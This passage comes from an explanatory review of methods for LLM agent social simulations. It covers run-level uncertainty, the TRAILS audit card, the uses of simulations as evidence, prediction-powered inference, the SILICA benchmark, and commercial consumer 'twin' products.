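Adding agents to a single run soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent agents can never exceed $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.05, even a million agents in one run are worth at most 20 independent ones. Estimating $\rho$ requires comparing runs, so a researcher with only one run has no reliable way to calculate the margin of error. Smaller groups may also behave differently from large ones, so a researcher studying a crowd of 100 has to simulate several crowds of that size.

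Ye and colleagues treat each run as one observation. On that basis, GPT-5.2's drop of 75.2 points has a 95% confidence interval of 62.0 to 88.3, or about 13 points either way. Each version of the persona produced 600 choices (two agents making ten choices in each of 30 runs), and treating them as independent would have given a margin of only about 3.5 points. The wider interval also implies that the drop varied between matched pairs of runs with a standard deviation of about 35 points, so a researcher who ran each version once might well have seen a drop of 40 points.

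### Eight copies of the same agent

In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested in November whether copies of one model remain interchangeable after they talk. Each run had eight agents with the same model and instructions, except that half received one private briefing on how to divide a budget and half received another. The two halves held separate conversations for 30 rounds. Every agent took a ten-question personality test, unrelated to budgets, before and after the conversations.

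Zheng and colleagues added up how far each agent's scores moved on five traits, each rated from 1 to 5, and averaged the totals:

| | Community grant | Company budget |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing only | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Briefing and 30 rounds of writing alone | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Briefing and 30 rounds of conversation | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Conversation added about 0.92 points in the first scenario and 0.91 in the second, or roughly 0.18 per trait. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. But agents that wrote privately for 30 rounds showed about three quarters of the same extra change, and the remaining difference between writing alone and talking could be due to chance. Most of the effect seems to come from a long history of generated text, whether or not the agents talk to each other.

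All eight agents could also change their answers without becoming more alike, so a change in answers doesn't by itself show dependence between agents. The intraclass correlation measures dependence more directly, and it provides only weak evidence of it here. Among agents that talked, the correlation was −0.08 in one scenario and 0.03 in the other, which gives a design effect of at most 1.24. The largest design effect, 1.9, came from agents that never spoke to each other.

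These estimates are rough because each comes from only five to eight runs. They may also miss some dependence, because the two halves of each group had different briefings and no contact, so agents could have grown more alike within each half without the whole group doing so. The wording of their views on the budget did converge within the halves, though some of that may be shared vocabulary.

Zheng and colleagues recommend calculating uncertainty from whole runs and comparing each simulation with a version in which agents don't interact. They cite OASIS, a social-media simulator, as a case where researchers instead calculated confidence intervals from posts and comments within one simulated process. The advice is good even though the correlations they found are small, because a researcher can't know in advance how strongly one agent's choices will affect the others.

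### How to audit a simulation

To make such checks routine, Ye and colleagues propose a checklist called TRAILS. It lists eight features of a simulation's design, such as the model, the agents' memory and the shape of the network, and five features of its presentation, such as layout, wording and the order of instructions. An accompanying "audit card" has five steps, which we can apply to the office rumour:

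1. State the claim and what would count as preserving it. For example, the least popular colleague hears the news last in at least 80% of runs.
2. List the possible changes and decide which have a meaningful counterpart in real life. The strength of Omar's friendships does, but the order in which the prompt lists the staff does not.
3. Record the chosen changes, the models, the number of runs and the acceptable tolerance before looking at any results.
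4. Report how much each change affected the result, and how certain that is.
5. Limit the claim to what survived.

If Omar hears last in every version, the claim is "robust" within the range tested. The claim is "scope-limited" if he hears last only when colleagues meet in pairs, and "implementation-sensitive" if he hears last only when the prompt lists his name last. If there are too few runs to tell, the claim is "inconclusive".

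By this standard, Ye and colleagues judge the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably to be implementation-sensitive. In May, they judged the claim that the other simulation produces an echo chamber to be scope-limited. In October, they changed that verdict to inconclusive, noting that a change in strength doesn't establish whether an echo chamber is present. Setting a firm criterion in the first step would have avoided this problem.

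The second step depends heavily on the researcher's judgement. Ye and colleagues treat the frequency with which agents become active as an irrelevant technical setting, although how often people post seems to be a real feature of social media. A researcher could also protect a fragile claim by waiting for the results and then classifying any change that undermined it as relevant. Recording the decision in advance makes this harder.

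### Is the audit worth the cost?

Testing every combination of the 13 features is impractical. With two alternatives to the original setting of each feature, it would take about 1.6 million versions of the simulation. Changing one feature at a time reduces this to 27 versions, but running each one 30 times on four models still takes 3,240 runs, and even one run can be expensive, as Smallville's was.

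Ye and colleagues reply that the amount of checking should depend on what a study claims. A study that only suggests an idea needs a few checks, while one that recommends a policy needs many. They advise researchers to start with the features most likely to produce the claimed result, try a reasonable range of alternatives on several families of models, and report what they left untested. This seems sensible, and small models make the checks easier to run. Bin Tareaf completed 9,115 runs on one consumer graphics card. But the largest and most expensive simulations, which few people can repeat, will often have the least support for their claims. Changing one feature at a time can also miss problems that appear only when several features change together.

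Another objection is that studies of people are also sensitive to the choice of participants, the wording of questions and the method of analysis. Ye and colleagues agree, but point out that other fields have standard ways of handling this, such as repeating an analysis under many reasonable assumptions.

If a change in wording alters how real people answer a question, researchers learn something about people, but the same effect in agents is a finding about a language model and may or may not apply to people. Researchers could test this by giving human players the same instructions in prose and in bullet points. If the players' cooperation also fell by 75 points, the agents' sensitivity would be evidence that they simulate people well.

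## What a simulation can be used as evidence for

How accurate and stable a simulation has to be depends on how its results will be used. Suppose a manager uses a simulation to find out why some staff always hear the news late, and it gives her a wrong idea. She loses an afternoon if she checks the idea with her staff, but the mistake does far more harm if she reorganises the whole building because of it.

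| Use | Example | What the simulation has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | Perhaps unpopular colleagues hear news last | Very little, if someone then tests the idea on people |
| Piloting a study | Which of three questionnaires about gossip will work best? | Which option is better |
| Explaining a mechanism | Omar hears late because nobody confides in him | The reasons behind the result |
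| Predicting the effect of a policy | Shared lunches would bring news to everyone within two days | The size of a change that nobody has observed yet |

### Ideas and pilot studies

Anthis and colleagues make the most optimistic case in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), but they claim fairly little for current simulations. They think researchers can already use them cautiously for exploratory work such as pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives.

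Anthis and colleagues list five problems: too little diversity, bias, sycophancy (answers that please the user), alienness and poor generalisation to new situations. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) describes alienness as output that looks accurate but doesn't reflect the underlying social process. Anthis and colleagues consider all five tractable and suggest remedies. For example, interviews could make agents more diverse, and asking a model to predict as an expert would instead of playing a persona could reduce sycophancy. The study of 1,052 interviewed Americans supports the first suggestion, since richer prompts made its agents more varied.

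There is much less evidence on new situations. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one of the 53 studies reviewed by Anthis and colleagues compared models with people on new scenarios.

Hullman and colleagues also examine simulating many possible studies and running only the promising ones with people. They cite Cui, Li and Zhou (2025), who repeated 156 experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human studies had found none.

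Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas, 10 of which describe real effects. At those rates, the simulation would flag about 8 of the 10 real effects and about 75 of the other 90 ideas. About one in ten flagged ideas would be right, so she would do just as well by picking ideas at random.

This is close to the worst case, because both percentages are maximums that depend on the model, and some of the human studies may have missed real effects. Ranking ideas by the size of the simulated effect may work better than testing each effect for significance, because a large simulated sample can make even a tiny difference significant. In another study that Hullman and colleagues cite, simulations correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, but both errors involved smaller effects, and most effects in social science are small.

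Agents can also test a questionnaire before people see it. They may well notice a missing option or a question that contradicts an earlier one. They are probably worse at finding questions that people would misunderstand, because digital twins tend to know more than the people they imitate.

### Explaining why something happens

To explain a result, a researcher has to know which part of the simulation produced it. This was already difficult with classic agents. Larooij and Törnberg recall that researchers could almost never replicate each other's agent-based models, and that some findings turned out to be software bugs. Critics complained that the agents were too simple and that nobody had properly checked the models against data.

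Language models address the first complaint but make the second harder to answer, because researchers must validate a program whose behaviour they can't trace and which may become erratic in situations unlike its training data. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such simulations lack both the simplicity of formal models and the empirical support of data-driven methods. The studies they reviewed were often validated by whether the output looked plausible, or by outcomes only loosely connected to the mechanism being tested.

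Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, go further and argue that realism itself can get in the way. They start from the Bass model, a standard account of how a new product spreads:

$$f(t) = [p + qF(t)]\,[1 - F(t)]$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of people who already have the product, and $f(t)$ is the share who adopt it in the current period. The parameter $p$ represents outside influence such as advertising, and $q$ represents the influence of people who already have the product. With $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.15$, once half the population has the product, another $(0.01 + 0.075) \times 0.5 = 4.25\%$ adopt it in the next year. If $q$ doubles, the figure rises to 8%, so a researcher can see how much word of mouth matters by changing only $q$.

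Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the formula with 100 language-model agents, including Novy, who loves new technology, and Stony, who distrusts it. Five difficulties follow:

- One step of the model is a year, but a conversation lasts minutes, so a single chat has to stand for a year of influence.
- Left alone, Novy and Stony may talk about the weather, so the researcher has to steer them towards the product and cut them off after a few turns.
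- A rule such as "adopt after seeing six advertisements" would make their decisions clear, but it would also make the conversations pointless.
- Stony has to stay in character and yet change his mind believably over the years.
- At the end, the researcher has an adoption curve and a mountain of dialogue, but no number like $q$ that she can change to see what caused the curve.

Language-model agents have been rated weak for explanation and mixed for prediction. They are considered better suited to mock trials, negotiations and clinical role-play, where researchers study the conversation itself.

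The Bass model suits their argument unusually well because it doesn't need conversations. But a rumour does spread through conversation, and over days instead of years, so the mismatch in time mostly disappears. The researcher can also keep some numbers to change. For example, lowering Ivo's tie to Lena from 4 to −5 is as clear an intervention as doubling $q$. She can then study how ties affect the rumour in her simulation. But she still can't see why the language model has Ivo respond to that score as he does, so she needs other evidence that ties affect people in the same way.

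### Which patterns to trust

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that imperfect agents can still support some conclusions. Their main concern is that a language model tends to act like an "average persona" and vary much less than real people. They advise researchers to claim only qualitative patterns in the whole group if the agents' average is about right but their variety is too low. They consider exact percentages riskier and would put little weight on any single agent's path. If the average is wrong too, the simulation may be no use for understanding people.

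In one example, players of a game try to guess two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4's guesses peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's did, but GPT-4 chose other numbers much less often. The simulation could therefore support the claim that people favour those three numbers, but not an estimate of how many people choose each.

But even a qualitative pattern can depend on how much people differ. Suppose five colleagues are considering a petition, and each will sign once enough others have signed. If they need 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 earlier signatures, the first person signs, then the second, and eventually everyone does. If all five need 2, the average is the same but nobody signs. A simulation that matches only the average could therefore predict the wrong outcome.

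Wu and colleagues recognise this, and ask for stronger checks of variety when a study concerns tipping points or other results that depend on it. Nine of the 21 studies they reviewed concerned such results, but only four of those nine checked both the average and the variety. Most researchers were more careful about their conclusions, claiming only qualitative patterns in 18 of the 21 studies.

### Predicting what a policy would do

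Li and Tao argue that realistic role-play doesn't make a group's behaviour valid, because many policies work by changing people's surroundings. Suppose a company staggers its lunch breaks so that Ivo and Lena no longer eat together. If the researcher only announces the change in every prompt, the agents may complain about the new schedule while the program keeps seating Ivo and Lena at the same table. The rumour then spreads as before, and the policy appears to have failed. To test the policy, the researcher has to change which agents meet in the simulation.

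Li and Tao want researchers to specify the environment openly, log what happens in it, and report how much the results depend on the starting conditions, the order of turns and the model.

One objection is that writing so many rules brings back the rigid old models, with a language model only narrating them. As Li and Tao reply, leaving out the rules only hides the assumptions. But an explicit rule can still be wrong, because someone has to know or guess whom Ivo will eat with after the change.

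Even when agents don't interact, using them in place of people can produce wrong findings if their answers are accurate only on average. Suppose supporters of two parties each donate $50 on average, but a model predicts $55 for one party and $45 for the other. The errors cancel out, yet a researcher would find a $10 difference between the parties that doesn't exist. Hullman and colleagues describe a test in which a model's labels were right 90% of the time. An estimate based on those labels was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

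Hullman and colleagues say that a researcher can safely replace people with a model in new situations only if the model hasn't trained on the kind of situation under study. She also needs to know that the model's errors won't distort the comparison she wants to make. But a researcher who knew that much about the errors would have little need for the simulation.

### What better models would solve

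A model that could imitate every individual perfectly would remove most of the problems on Anthis and colleagues' list and give Wu and colleagues the variety they want. Li and Tao would still object that perfectly imitated individuals in an unrealistic environment can produce unrealistic results. Larooij and Törnberg's demand for validation would also remain, since someone would have to show that the imitation was perfect in the situation being studied.

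A researcher could run a perfect copy of an office a thousand times and change one friendship each time, which she can't do with a real office. That would teach her a great deal about causes, even if she never understood why each person acted as they did. Zeng and colleagues' objection would also apply to the copy, because it would be as hard to understand as the office itself, but the objection seems too pessimistic.

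The researchers disagree less about current models. Anthis and colleagues recommend exploratory uses, and none of the others thinks that realistic-looking agents are enough to show how a policy would affect people.

### Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

A researcher who has some human data can combine them with simulated answers. One method that Hullman and colleagues describe, prediction-powered inference, uses the answers of $n$ real people, the model's predictions for the same people, and its predictions for $N$ others from the same population:

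$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y}_n - \lambda\left(\bar{f}_n - \bar{f}_N\right)$$

Here $\bar{Y}_n$ is the real people's average answer. The model's average prediction is $\bar{f}_n$ for those people and $\bar{f}_N$ for the others. The weight given to the predictions is $\lambda$.

Suppose a company asks 100 employees whether they would tell a friend at work a colleague's secret, and 40% say yes. A model predicts 25% for the same 100 people and 28% for 10,000 other employees. The model's predictions are much too low, but they should be too low by about the same amount for both groups, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of the error. The remaining 3-point difference suggests that the 100 employees are slightly more discreet than the rest of the company. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $40 - (25 - 28) = 43\%$.

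How much weight that hint deserves depends on the correlation $r$ between the model's predictions and people's real answers. When the simulated sample is much larger than the human one, the best choice of $\lambda$ makes $n$ people worth about $n/(1 - r^2)$ people. In our example:

| Correlation | Best $\lambda$ | Corrected estimate | 100 people are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 40.6% | 104 |
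| 0.35 | 0.38 | 41.1% | 114 |
| 0.70 | 0.76 | 42.3% | 194 |

Digital twins achieved a correlation of about 0.2 on new questions, which adds the equivalent of only four people. Giving the predictions full weight ($\lambda = 1$) at that correlation would reduce the 100 real people to the equivalent of only about 67, because the model would add more noise than information.

Published gains are also small. Hullman and colleagues cite a study that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone. In another study, which started from 100 human answers to large social surveys, the gain was at most 14%.

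Unlike trusting the agents' answers directly, the method doesn't require an unbiased model. But the real and simulated people must come from the same population, or the researcher must reweight them to match. The model must also not have trained on the answers used to correct it. Finally, the human sample must be large enough to measure the model's errors reliably, and Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that a sample that large may be enough to answer the question without the model.

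### When a whole office is one observation

Hullman and colleagues assume that observations are independent. That is reasonable for people who fill in a questionnaire alone, but coworkers who gossip influence each other, as do agents in the same simulation run. In a study of how news spreads, a whole office is therefore one observation.

Suppose a researcher measures the share of staff who have heard a piece of news after a week. She studies 20 offices with 50 people each, so she has data on 1,000 people but $n$ is only 20. If the share varies between offices with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, her average has a margin of error of about ±12 points.

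To correct a simulation with these data, she would have to simulate each of the 20 offices, after finding out who works there, who likes whom and who heard the news first. She would then simulate many other offices of the same kind. She would also need to know how closely simulated offices track real ones. A correlation of 0.35 across her 20 offices would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.69, so she couldn't tell whether the simulation was helping.

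Correcting the agents' questionnaire answers beforehand wouldn't solve this, because the formula adjusts an average after the answers are in. If agents pass on secrets too rarely, the researcher can raise her estimate of how many people would tell a friend. But that doesn't change what happened in the simulated office, where Lena still hasn't told Ruth, Ruth hasn't congratulated Marta, and Marta hasn't fallen out with Ivo.

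The method is more practical for small groups and short events because researchers can observe many of them. The hiring experiment with 138 three-person groups and the comparison with 198 Twitter cascades might provide suitable data. A national election provides only one observation, which comes too late to correct the forecast.

### Three tiers of claims

Bin Tareaf proposes a simpler safeguard in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, which is to grade each claim by the tests it has passed. His SILICA benchmark has three tiers:

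| Tier | What a claim has to do | Claims that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: exploratory | Hold in the original set-up with at least one model | All but one of the findings |
| 2: robust | Also keep its direction in at least 80% of altered set-ups, in at least three model families, and not reverse when the payoffs change | Groups agree on a shared name |
| 3: transferable | Also match the human figure in an equivalence test, with transcripts that fit the mechanism seen in people | None |

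A claim can qualify for the bottom tier, "exploratory", even if the simulated agents don't behave like people. For example, "punishment makes groups less generous" would qualify because some of SILICA's models behaved that way, although the human result was the opposite. This is acceptable if readers take "exploratory" to mean "worth testing", but a careless reader could take it as weak support for the claim.

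The only claim in the second tier passed in three model families, the minimum for that tier. Two of them, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, come from the same developer. If we count those two as one family, the claim drops to the first tier.

The payoff test is also a strange way to test this claim. It changes the naming game so that agents earn points for choosing different names, and the claim passes if agreement doesn't reverse. But people would probably stop agreeing if they earned points for disagreeing. An agent that keeps agreeing may be ignoring the payoffs, and the benchmark would count this as robustness.

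The third tier requires both human data and evidence about the mechanism, so it is much closer to what a policy prediction needs. Groups of agents came nearest to it in the naming game, but even with shuffled lists of names they agreed between 2 and 28 times faster than a classic model, which typically takes 2,076 interactions. Bin Tareaf didn't include the tiers in the analysis plan he published before his runs, so the tiers are best treated as a proposal for later studies.

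### Simulated customers for sale

Companies already pay Simile to survey AI twins of real consumers instead of doing ordinary market research. Investors valued Simile at $2 billion in July, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026). Simile bases its twins on long interviews, while its competitor Aaru builds simulated populations quickly from public and licensed data.

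Huxiu reports that Aaru repeated a complex survey by the consulting firm EY in one day, with results close to the original. Aaru also got the 2024 election wrong. One survey and one election are too few to show whether the method works, and the survey match is weaker evidence if the model could have learned the original results from its training data. Huxiu notes that the industry has no common standard of accuracy.

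A high score can also measure something other than resemblance to people. MatrAIx, a research project led by Harvard and MIT, has created 8.3 billion personas, each defined by 1,290 characteristics. In 400 controlled experiments, its agents followed their assigned personas 91.5% of the time. This result shows that the agents usually act in line with their descriptions, but not that real people who fit those descriptions would act the same way.

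Simile's founders have published more relevant evidence in their study of interviewed Americans, but the interviews only helped agents predict survey answers, not choices in games played for real money. Huxiu reports that Simile has built 400,000 twins for the pharmacy chain CVS, to help more patients take their medicine as prescribed. Taking medicine is a behavior, so twins that predict survey answers well may not predict it well.

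CVS's investment arm owns part of Simile, according to 中财网's *AI公司Simile五个月估值达20亿美元* (2026), so CVS's decision to buy the twins isn't independent evidence that they work. But CVS could test them better than most customers can, by recording which patients the twins predict will stop taking their medicine and then checking which patients come back for a refill.
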